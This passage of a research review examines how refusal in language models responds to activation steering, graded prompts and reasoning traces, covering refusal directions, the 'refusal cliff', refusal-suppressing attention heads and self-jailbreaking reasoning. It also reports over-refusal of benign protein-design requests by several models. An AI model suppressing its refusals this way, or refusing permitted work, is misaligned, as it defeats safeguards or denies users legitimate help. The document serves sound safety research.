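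The results for open-ended text are more convincing. The researchers removed the sharp component from the steering vector, generated 50 replies per condition and scored them with automatic classifiers. The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 conditions, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. In one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gains on sycophancy were smaller, between 0.01 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a repeat test with 200 replies. Models refused harmful requests more often with the cleaned vector than with the original.

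Two other checks support the idea that the sharp component causes harm. On Llama, it made up 2.6% of the vector's squared norm, but removing it shrank the gap between steered and unsteered next-token distributions by a factor of 3 to 4. On sycophancy, where the original vectors often pushed the wrong way, the cleaned vector beat a sign-flipped one in 8 of 10 conditions, so the problem was not only that some vectors had the wrong sign.

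### Whether a reversal is an abrupt flip

These results support removing the sharp component, but they don't show that reversals are abrupt. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the log-odds of the intended one are a·s + b, where s is the steering strength. The sign of a determines whether steering works as intended, and its size determines how suddenly the answer changes. If b = 0 and a = −0.5, a strength of 1 lowers the probability of the intended answer from 50% to 38%, which is a gradual reversal. If a = 5 instead, the same strength raises the probability from 50% to 99.3%, which is an abrupt change in the intended direction.

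In the two-answer case, the main term of the curvature along the steering vector is proportional to a²·p(1 − p), so it is the same for a and −a. High curvature can therefore explain why a small component has a large effect, but not why the effect goes the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* suggests that sharp directions respond to surface features, such as wording and format, which sometimes correlate with the opposite of the intended behavior. This is plausible and fits the A/B biases that Tan and colleagues found, but it is an additional assumption about the training data.

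The results don't show a simple link between curvature and reversals either. Toxicity in one layer of Qwen had a condition number of only 51 and a reversal rate of 100%, while sentiment in one layer of Mistral had a condition number of 880 and a reversal rate of 60%.

Averaging over strengths also hides how the reversal rate changes with strength. Suppose a model gives the intended answer to every prompt at the five lowest strengths and the opposite answer at the five highest. Its answers flip along the sweep, and the average reversal rate is 50%. The average would also be 50% if the model gave the opposite answer to half of the prompts at every strength and never to the other half, even though no answer would flip along the sweep.

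A local measurement of curvature can also miss a nearby boundary. With a = 10, the factor a²·p(1 − p) is 25 where p is 50% but about 0.7 where p is 99.3%. The same direction therefore appears sharp when measured in the middle of the transition and fairly flat when measured on the plateau beside it. Janiak and colleagues' plateaus pose the same problem, because a direction that is flat at the starting point could still lead to an abrupt change farther along.

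Researchers could test the link directly by sweeping steering strength in small steps along sharp and flat directions and recording each prompt's log-odds. The slope would show whether steering went the wrong way, and the transition width would show whether the change was abrupt. If sharp directions produced narrower transitions at equal distances, curvature would help predict abrupt changes as well as unreliable steering.

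### Several directions for one behavior

Recent studies have found several refusal directions, whereas early steering work found one that seemed to control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected prompts for 11 kinds of refusal, including requests for help with crimes, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. They computed a separate refusal direction for each kind.

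In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions computed from different samples of prompts for the same kind of refusal had similarities of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences.

Steering along the different directions had similar effects. The test set was built so that the unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma, strong steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer.

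The directions differed more at intermediate strengths than at high ones, so measuring only at high strength would make them look more alike than they are. Refusal rose steeply along the safety directions and more gradually along those for missing abilities or information. The gap between justified and unjustified refusals was also largest at intermediate strengths and closed as steering grew stronger.

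The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. Gemma cited its limited abilities in all 25 sampled refusals when steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, but cited safety or ethics in every sampled refusal when steered along a general safety direction. Llama's reasons differed less clearly between the two directions.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer. They used 213 sets of four prompts, matching each refused prompt with a similar one that the model answers. The cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. The differences between them became pronounced only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude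 that the model first selects refusal and then selects a reason for it.

Steering along these directions increased refusal most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. The scale of the activations may explain part of this difference, because the same steering strength can have a large effect in one model and a small effect in another. To make models refuse nearly everything, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 100 in Gemma, with vectors of length 1.

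Even several directions may not capture refusal completely. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that combinations of five directions in Llama-3.1-8B still missed part of refusal in general contexts. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the activations and the written reasoning jointly carry refusal in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

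### The monotonic-scaling requirement

Some researchers build the expected response to steering into the definition of a refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, require the probability of refusal to change monotonically with steering strength. For a direction r that promotes refusal and any two strengths s₁ < s₂, this means

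P(refusal at s₁) ≤ P(refusal at s₂)

The requirement excludes anti-steering and curves that rise and then fall, but it allows abrupt changes. A logistic curve meets it whether its steepness k is 10 or 100.

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for directions along which refusal increases with steering strength. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it at one fixed strength made the model refuse harmless requests. Other parts of the objective limited side effects. The training didn't check whether refusal kept increasing below or above that strength, so it could accept a direction whose refusal curve rises, dips and rises again. The researchers also note that very strong steering makes the output degenerate, so refusal can increase with strength only over a limited range.

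They extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative, since a negative weight could work against refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen family, larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions. So even if refusal rises monotonically along each direction, there are many such directions.

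Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. The researchers also looked for directions that remain independent through all the layers, and found several. The cones suggest that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal, and these independent directions are stronger evidence for it.

Real sweeps can violate the requirement. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that refusal can fall and then rise again as steering gets stronger, more often in Llama and Ministral than in Qwen. Xu and colleagues' formula allows this reversal.

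A direct test would sweep many strengths and estimate the probability of refusal separately for each prompt, because an average can hide reversals.

### Between refusal and compliance

A model that stops refusing may deflect instead of complying, by changing the subject, giving a vague answer or describing itself. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) examined this in Gemma-2-9B with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Suppressing internal features linked to this kind of refusal reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40% of replies and raised deflections from 35% to 50%, leaving only 10% that were neither.

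Refusals fell from 100% to 35% according to a classifier based on refusal phrases, but when a language model rated how far each reply complied, the ratings changed little. The study used at most 20 prompts per category, so the percentages are imprecise, but the disagreement between the two measures is large. Someone who saw only the classifier's results could conclude that refusal had collapsed, although the tested model still disclosed very little.

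The wording of a refusal can also change gradually while the decision stays the same. Khindkar and Povarova steered the same kind of question along the direction for harmful content. At strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the replies contained 2.6, 4.0, 7.1, 9.5 and 10.4 safety-related expressions per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same length gave between 1.1 and 2.2. The model increasingly talked about harm instead of about being a language model. It still refused more than 80% of the time, so a yes/no score would have shown little of this change.

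Phrase counts become even less reliable at high strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a phrase-based classifier with an independent judge on 160 replies. The classifier found only 46 of the 80 replies that the judge labeled as refusals, and most of those it missed declined without a stock phrase. The two agreed on 78% of all replies, but on only 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20. At those strengths the text often broke down into repetition, which the classifier counted as non-refusal because it lacked refusal phrases. A sweep scored this way can therefore show refusal disappearing at the strength where the text becomes incoherent.

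## Experiments that change the prompt in small steps

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone who uses a model can change the prompt. Prompts are harder to interpolate than activations because text is discrete. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a team?" differ by one word, and no text lies halfway between them. Researchers have worked around this by blending the embeddings of two words, changing a number in the text one unit at a time, and writing requests that differ in degree, for example in how dangerous they are.

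### Blending two words

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a question with a blend of two words' embeddings. They asked Llama 3 8B whether a blend of "apples" and "bananas" was red, and the answer changed smoothly from yes to no as the blend shifted from "apples" to "bananas". When they asked whether the blend was a fruit, the model answered yes at every point.

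Marro and colleagues also asked for the most common color of the blend of apples and bananas. Llama 3 answered red for apples and yellow for bananas, but green in between. Gemma 1 and Mistral did the same, and Gemma 2 did so partially. They conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

A simpler explanation is that green is the second most likely answer for both fruits, because many apples and all unripe bananas are green. Suppose the probabilities of red, green and yellow are 70%, 25% and 5% for apples, and 5%, 25% and 70% for bananas. If the logits change at a constant rate along the path, green has a probability of 40% at the midpoint, and red and yellow have 30% each.

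The same paper describes another way to change a prompt continuously. In an attention step, each token contributes to a weighted average. Marro and colleagues multiplied a token's weight by a "duration" below 1 and shifted the positions of the following tokens closer to match. They gave Llama 3 a sentence with the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they shortened the four words, the most likely answer fell from 4 to 1. The probabilities of neighboring answers crossed smoothly, but greedy decoding would have shown three sudden switches.

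### How smooth the curves are

A transformer without routing can't produce a true discontinuity, so the paper's title is less surprising than it sounds, and the steepness of the curves matters more. Marro and colleagues measured steepness on 50 pairs of objects, with four yes/no questions per pair and 40 steps per path. They divided each curve's maximum slope by its total range, so a straight line would score 1. The average was 6.2, with models ranging from 5.0 (Llama 3) to 9.3 (Phi 3). On a logistic curve from 0 to 1, a maximum slope of 6.2 means a transition width of about 0.18, so the typical curve is steeper than the apples and bananas example suggests.

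This average is a rough guide at best, because two of the four questions were about a property that both objects have or that neither has. The right answer to these questions was the same at both ends, so the probability of "yes" may vary by only a percentage point or two. Dividing by that small range can make a slight fluctuation look like a steep slope.

In 21% of the usable cases, moving steadily from one word to another also pushed the probability of "yes" or "no" above both of its end values, or below both, by at least five percentage points. The share was 32% in Llama 3 and 10% in Gemma 2.

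Still, the published examples look smoother than many of the activation paths in Janiak and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that the endpoints are similar in meaning. Janiak and colleagues also found nearly straight curves when two prompts ended in similar words. The number of layers can't explain the difference, because embeddings enter before the first layer, so every layer can sharpen the curve.

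The paper's other examples fit this explanation but hardly test it, because the researchers chose all 50 pairs for having something in common. Cats and dogs are both animals, for example, and water and juice are both drinks. Blends between logical operators come closest to a counterexample. AND and NAND give opposite results for every input, yet their blends behaved like "fuzzy" operators with intermediate truth values. But the models often got the answer wrong even with the unblended operators, so these curves are hard to interpret.

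The position of the blended word may also matter. Marro and colleagues changed a word in the middle of a question and left the later words unchanged, while Janiak and colleagues overwrote the activation from which the model predicts the next token. Using the same question but blending "apples" with an unrelated word would help separate the two explanations.

Some recent models use blended embeddings in normal operation. In soft thinking, the model reasons by feeding itself an average of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that replacing this blend with its most likely token barely changed the model's internal states. This could happen because the blend lay on the top token's plateau, but also because the top token usually had most of the weight or the alternatives were nearly interchangeable. When the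 probabilities were spread out, the candidates were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks.

### Changing a number in the prompt

A researcher who measures yes/no answers has to know in advance which behavior will change. Arnold and colleagues avoid this with the method mentioned in the first section, which they adapted from physics. For each point on a path, they average the output distributions at a few settings just below it (P₁) and just above it (P₂). Their preferred measure of the difference is equivalent to

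D = ½ · Σ (P₁(x) − P₂(x))² / (P₁(x) + P₂(x))

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. If "True" has a probability of 10% below the point and 90% above it, and "False" has the rest, D is 0.64. If the probabilities are 45% and 55%, D is only 0.01. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the researchers estimated it from about 10,000 sampled texts of ten tokens at each setting.

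Arnold and colleagues tested the method with the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", replacing T with a series of whole numbers. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat version of Llama 3 8B, D had a clear peak around 42 and was low elsewhere. The base models, which had no chat training, showed no peak. Arnold and colleagues take this to mean that only the tuned models can order whole numbers. But the base models might also be able to order them and just not respond to the prompt as a question.

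The peak shows that the detector works, but it is weak evidence about whether models resist small changes, because the correct answer switches at 42 and any model that answers correctly has to change abruptly there. The width of the change also can't be measured, since there are no whole numbers between 42 and 43 to test.

Another of their tests shows that a small change in the text can be a large one for the model. When the prompt was only a number, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. It encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two. Llama and Mistral divide numbers by different rules and had no peak there. A jump along a series of prompts may therefore come from how the text is split, and researchers should check this before looking for a cause in the layers.

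### Changing the sampling temperature

Arnold and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and varied the temperature, which produced the two peaks near 0.02 and 0.5 described in the first section. The 70-million-parameter model produced nearly fixed text below the first peak, varied but sensible text between the two, and random text above the second. Arnold and colleagues call the change at the second peak a crossover rather than a true phase transition, partly because it also appeared in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency, regardless of the words before them.

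Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) make a stronger case for a phase transition in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They argue that earlier studies, including Arnold and colleagues', didn't fully characterize the phases. They generated text with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, labeled each word with its part of speech, and measured how strongly distant words in a text were correlated. The total correlation grew in proportion to the length of the text below a temperature of about 1, but leveled off above it.

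This comes closer to the strict definition from physics because it shows what happens as the system grows, with size measured by text length. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in small models trained on five other languages.

Studies report different sampling temperatures for the transition. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, put it at about 1.2 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using a measure based on the similarity between token vectors. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) puts it at about 0.8. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

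These changes can occur without a boundary in activation space. Temperature only rescales the logits after the last layer, so the probabilities for the first token change smoothly with temperature. Long texts change more sharply because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next.

### Grading requests by risk

The most relevant experiment for safety would make a request slightly more harmful at each step and plot how often the model refuses. Such studies are hard to find, and those discussed here use only a few coarse steps, so this is the thinnest part of the evidence.

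*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has the best controls. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set describe the same kind of task and differ mainly in the protein involved. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. The researchers checked that prompt length and technical vocabulary didn't reveal the risk level. They ran each prompt five times on 19 models, and a panel of three other models classified the replies.

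| Model | Refusals, benign | Refusals, borderline | Refusals, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4% | 16% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0.4% | 1% |

The curve differs from model to model. Refusal rises fairly gradually in some models and steeply in others, and GPT-5.5 refused borderline requests slightly less often than benign ones. DeepSeek V3.2's curve is flat because the model refuses almost nothing in this field. It refused only one of 75 attempts at requests that the researchers wrote to be clearly unacceptable.

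Averages over tasks also hide sharper changes, because refusals of structure-prediction and scripting tasks jump at different risk levels. For the four Anthropic models together, the refusal rate for structure-prediction tasks rose from 10% for the benign version to 100% for the borderline version and stayed there. For scripting tasks, it rose only from 27% to 35% between those versions, then reached 100% for dual-use proteins.

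These jumps may come from filters rather than from the models themselves. Weidener and colleagues tested commercial services, some of which put separate filters around the model. The Anthropic models cited safety policy in 99.8% of their refusals, which the researchers consider more consistent with a filter and a few stock replies than with case-by-case reasoning. A filter that blocks everything above a fixed score would produce a jump even if the model's own responses changed gradually.

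The yes/no measure also makes the change look somewhat sharper than it is. Across all models and risk levels, 16% of replies helped with part of the task but held back important elements, and the refusal rates above don't count these.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, used more levels but less closely matched prompts. The study put 300 requests about ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings, to GPT-5.2, the largest Llama 3.1 model and two versions of Claude Sonnet (4 and 4.5). The refusal rate was 0.3% at the third of five harm levels and 57% at the fourth. The distance between levels is not fixed, and each level contains different requests. The jump could therefore come from an abrupt change in behavior, or from a gradual one if the fourth level is much more harmful than the third.

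Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that transitions are relatively sharp. This gap is largely due to the design, because with three wordings and one reply to each, the rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The models treated all three wordings alike for 75% to 94% of requests, which is better evidence of consistency. But many of those requests were clearly safe or clearly harmful, so one would expect agreement on them even if the curve were gradual.

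In some models, refusal barely follows severity. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used requests graded by severity in which the harm lay in the user's intent. OLMo-3's refusal rate varied between 0% and about 17%, without rising steadily as severity increased. The paper suggests that refusal in this model depends on harmful content at the surface of a request. If so, the refusal rate could still change steeply along another scale.

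### Where the threshold is and how well it separates requests

Two models can have the same overall refusal rate for different reasons. One may refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, while the other refuses at random. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty. Let h be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and f the share of harmless ones. Then

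d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½·(z(h) + z(f))

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. The threshold c measures how readily the model refuses in general, and a lower c means more refusals.

Applying these formulas to the benign and dual-use columns of the table gives Grok 4.20 a d′ of 2.8 and a c of 0.5. Kimi K2.6 has a d′ of 0.3 and a c of −1.5, so it refuses far more but hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of request. In the logistic curve from the first section, c depends on the midpoint t0. The sensitivity d′ depends on both the steepness k and the distance between the two sets of requests, so a high d′ alone doesn't prove that the change is abrupt.

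The refusal threshold can move between model versions without any gain in sensitivity. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign requests in *RefusalBench*, compared with 33% for Opus 4.6, while both refused all the dual-use requests. From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, 23 prompts changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way, where a prompt counts as refused if most of its five runs were refusals.

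### Harmless requests near the boundary

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) took last-layer activations for harmful prompts, benign prompts and prompts known to cause over-refusal, then reduced them to two dimensions. The three kinds formed separate clusters, and the over-refused prompts often lay near the boundary between the other two.

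The researchers used this to find new test cases by computing a direction from harmful prompts toward over-refused ones and selecting harmless prompts that lay far along it. By contrast, much of OR-Bench-80k, an earlier collection of prompts meant to be difficult, lay close to the benign cluster, and models rarely refused those prompts.

This fits the idea of a boundary, but a two-dimensional picture can make distant points look close. The choice of layer is a bigger problem, because a model has largely computed its next token by the last layer. An activation there may lie near the refusals because the model is about to refuse, rather than because it represents the request as borderline. The maps also don't show how quickly the refusal probability changes between the clusters.

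Repeated sampling identifies borderline prompts more directly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts with five random seeds. At a temperature of 1, 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers, while most got only refusals. At a temperature of 0, where the seed shouldn't matter, 5% to 12% still got both. Rounding differences like those that Du and colleagues found could explain this if refusing and answering were almost equally likely. A flip between two runs of the same prompt therefore shows that the prompt is near the midpoint of the curve, but not that the curve is steep.

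Training can change which requests a model refuses. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that mention the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Training on these pairs sharply reduced refusals of the harmless requests, while refusal rates stayed high for the requests the models were meant to refuse. So the trained models' refusals depended less on the topic and more on what the user wanted done. The pairs contain no intermediate requests, such as an explanation that leans slightly toward one side, so the results don't show whether refusal changes gradually or abruptly between explanation and advocacy.

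## Observations of refusal collapsing at the end of a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Researchers can record the activation at every token of the trace and use each one to estimate whether the model will refuse. The path in these studies is the trace itself, without any blending, and the position on it is how much of the trace the model has written.

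Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that several poorly aligned models appear likely to refuse a harmful request for most of their reasoning. The sign of refusal then disappears within the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff.

### How the refusal probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. Yin and colleagues used logistic regression:

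refusal score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation at one token, and training sets the vector w and the number b. The refusal score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the model will refuse.

The researchers drew their refusal examples from harmful requests in AdvBench, keeping those where the first 32 tokens of the reply included a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Their compliance examples were harmless requests and answers from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. They gave the model each prompt with its reasoning trace and the closing template, the fixed tokens that end the thinking (a marker and the line breaks around it). They trained the probe on the last-layer activation at the final token. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly, and the paper reports that it also worked well on JailbreakBench, a separate collection.

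This accuracy doesn't show whether the probe detects refusal or only harmful topics, because every refusal in the training data came from a harmful request and every non-refusal from a harmless one. Training also used only the final token, so the scores at earlier tokens are extrapolations.

The phrase matching adds a smaller bias. *Beyond a Single Direction* compared a similar method with human labels on 50 replies from a reasoning model, and the method caught only 36% of the refusals. The missed refusals wouldn't end up among the non-refusals here, because those came from other data, but the probe would learn mostly from refusals with stock phrases.

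### Which models show the cliff

The study covers ten open-weight reasoning models. Some learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and others by imitating a stronger model. The second group includes R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1.

In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score rises gradually to a plateau, then falls abruptly at the closing template. The plateau is about as high as in safer models of the same family. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, show little or no drop, and their scores may rise at the end.

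The drop is small in the early layers of the two R1-distilled models and grows with depth. This could mean that the later layers suppress refusal, or that the probe works less well on earlier layers, since the paper describes training it only on last-layer activations.

When the researchers cut the thinking short and inserted the closing template early, the drop in refusal at the end of the trace became smaller and the models refused more often. The template therefore can't account for the whole drop, because the shortened traces also contained it.

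*Beyond a Single Direction* seems to show that thinking has the opposite effect. Steering R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal made it comply with 39% of requests when the researchers kept the original trace and 70% when they removed it, so the trace was reinforcing refusal. But this study used only requests that the model normally refused. The two results are consistent if a trace strengthens whichever outcome it has been leading to. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, it complied with 94% of requests. It still complied with 48% when the researchers kept the new trace and switched the steering off.

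### The attention heads behind the drop

An attention step has several heads that work in parallel, each copying different information from earlier tokens. Yin and colleagues ran each head's output at the cliff through the probe separately, without the final σ. Most heads had little effect, but a small number, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed the score strongly toward compliance. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

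The researchers set the output of these heads to zero to test whether they cause the drop. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but this was almost certain to happen because the heads had been chosen for lowering that score. The effect on behavior is better evidence. With only 3% of heads removed, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply fell below 10%. The unmodified R1-distilled models gave harmful replies to 19% to 38% of these requests, depending on the model and the test.

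Removing heads can also damage a model's writing, and a garbled reply doesn't count as harmful. Yin and colleagues therefore avoided generating text with 10% of heads removed. Removing 3% of heads at random would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing these particular heads. Yin and colleagues don't recommend removing heads as a practical fix, partly because the same heads may serve other tasks and models can compensate for lost parts.

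### Repairing the models with selected examples

The proposed fix is to fine-tune the model on the requests where the cliff is steepest. For each example, the researchers subtracted the final refusal score from the score on the plateau. They then trained on the 700 examples with the largest difference, out of about 40,000. (That is about 1.7%, although the paper's introduction gives 1.3%.)

Each cell below gives R1-Distill-Llama-8B first and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B second. WildJailbreak is a test that includes deceptive requests, and MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning.

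| Training examples | Harmful replies, JailbreakBench | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| About 21,600 chosen by keywords | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
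| 700 chosen by the cliff | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

The 700 examples achieved most of the safety gain and reduced accuracy less than the larger sets. But the comparison didn't include 700 random examples, so it can't show that the cliff is a good way to choose them. Other small sets also work. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples chosen without reference to a cliff. Harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 0.3% on one benchmark, but over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 25.2% on another. Yin and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal for their own method.

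The selection may also depend mainly on a low final score, and less on the cliff itself. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict harmful replies in seven reasoning models. Single-token scores changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Yin and colleagues' formula takes the highest score in the trace as the plateau. If their scores are similarly noisy, almost every harmful request will have a high maximum, and the method will mainly select requests with a low final score. The model is about to answer those requests, and a simpler filter could also find them.

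### Locating the decision by resampling

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied the same question mainly through generated text. They tested the two R1-distilled models along with Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five traces and then five answers from each trace. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the tested models, scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

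Answers to a prompt varied less when they came from the same reasoning trace, which suggests that the trace affects the outcome. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation was 0.21 across all answers to a prompt but 0.11 among answers from the same trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003. Part of this difference is statistical, because five answers tend to vary less than 25 even if the trace has no effect. Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For a request about identity theft, the five traces had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten answers from each trace had the same score.

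To find where in a trace the outcome became fixed, the researchers kept its first sentence, then its first two, and so on. Each time, they let the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. The variation in outcome often collapsed after one sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B but declined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. The models differ in size and training, so the cause of this difference is unclear. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety rules in its traces, while the paper mentions no documented training of this kind for the R1-distilled models.

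The wording of a trace's first sentence could matter a great deal. For the identity theft request, traces that opened with "someone is asking me how to" had an average score of 0.00 over 15 runs, while those that opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" averaged 0.98. The same openings had a similar effect in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with averages of 0.13 and 1.00, perhaps because both models learned from R1. Some openings were less decisive and gave averages near 0.5.

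These results cover only 32 prompts per model. The researchers chose prompts whose outcome varied between reasoning traces but hardly varied within a single trace, which excludes any prompt whose outcome was still undecided when the reasoning ended.

### When refusal is settled

Both studies indicate that the prompt alone doesn't always determine whether a reasoning model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the outcome by changing the trace, and Yin and colleagues changed the refusal rate by shortening it. Their results differ on timing, since in R1-Distill-Llama-8B resampling often places the decision in the first sentence, while the probe shows refusal dropping in the last few tokens.

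Both observations could be correct, because the two methods measure different things. Resampling shows when the outcome becomes predictable from the text. The closing template is always the same, so any differences in its effect on the activations come from the text before it. An opening sentence could therefore make compliance nearly certain even if the refusal score stayed high until the template.

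The results are harder to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' view that the model intends to refuse throughout the plateau. Many of the traces that led to compliance opened by treating the harmful request as a problem to solve. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes a related pattern in models trained to reason about math or code, which introduce benign assumptions about the user in their traces to justify answering. The plateau might instead reflect the harmful topic, which is present in the trace whether or not the model will refuse. Earlier work cited in *Beyond a Single Direction* found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

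Researchers can test whether the refusal score measures an intention to refuse by probing traces whose opening makes compliance almost certain. If the score is still high in the middle of those traces, it is measuring something else.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on models' decisions about both harmful and harmless requests, which avoided confusing a request's topic with its outcome. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The activation at the first token of the trace already predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The separation between future refusals and future compliances then shrank during the thinking and grew again toward the end. A plateau followed by a cliff would fit the second half of this pattern, because requests with different outcomes would look alike until the thinking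 ended.

Ri and colleagues also conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the thinking. They cut traces off at several points, sampled eight answers from each and found that answers from the same point mostly agreed. However, answers that agree with each other at 20% could still differ from those at 100%. Another test supports the conclusion more directly. Switching thinking on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and type of prompt.

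### What the drop does and doesn't measure

The refusal score is a probe's output rather than observed behavior, and part of its drop at the end of the trace may come from applying the probe at token positions where it wasn't trained. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests. A perfect probe would average 0.6 at the final token. If the same probe responded mainly to harmful topics during the thinking, it might average 0.9 over those earlier tokens. The score would then fall by 0.3 at the end, even if the model's decision to refuse or comply with each request had been fixed since the first sentence of its thinking.

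Yamaguchi and colleagues give more reason for this concern. They computed refusal directions from the tokens at the end of the prompt and from the tokens of the trace, and found that the two generally had low cosine similarity. A direction that works well at one position may therefore work poorly at another.

Yang and colleagues found a collapse at the start of the trace. They extracted refusal vectors from ordinary chat models and measured how strongly the activations of related R1-distilled models pointed along them. This measure fell sharply at the first generated token. Almost all traces, including those that ended in refusal, began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B the drop also occurred on harmless requests. The collapses at the start and end of the trace thus both occur where the next token is highly predictable and mainly opens or closes the thinking.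 Such tokens may shift the activations for reasons unrelated to refusal.

However, when Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning trace to begin with the word "Safety", harmful replies fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This shows that the first token can redirect a trace, but not that the original drop in refusal caused the harmful replies.

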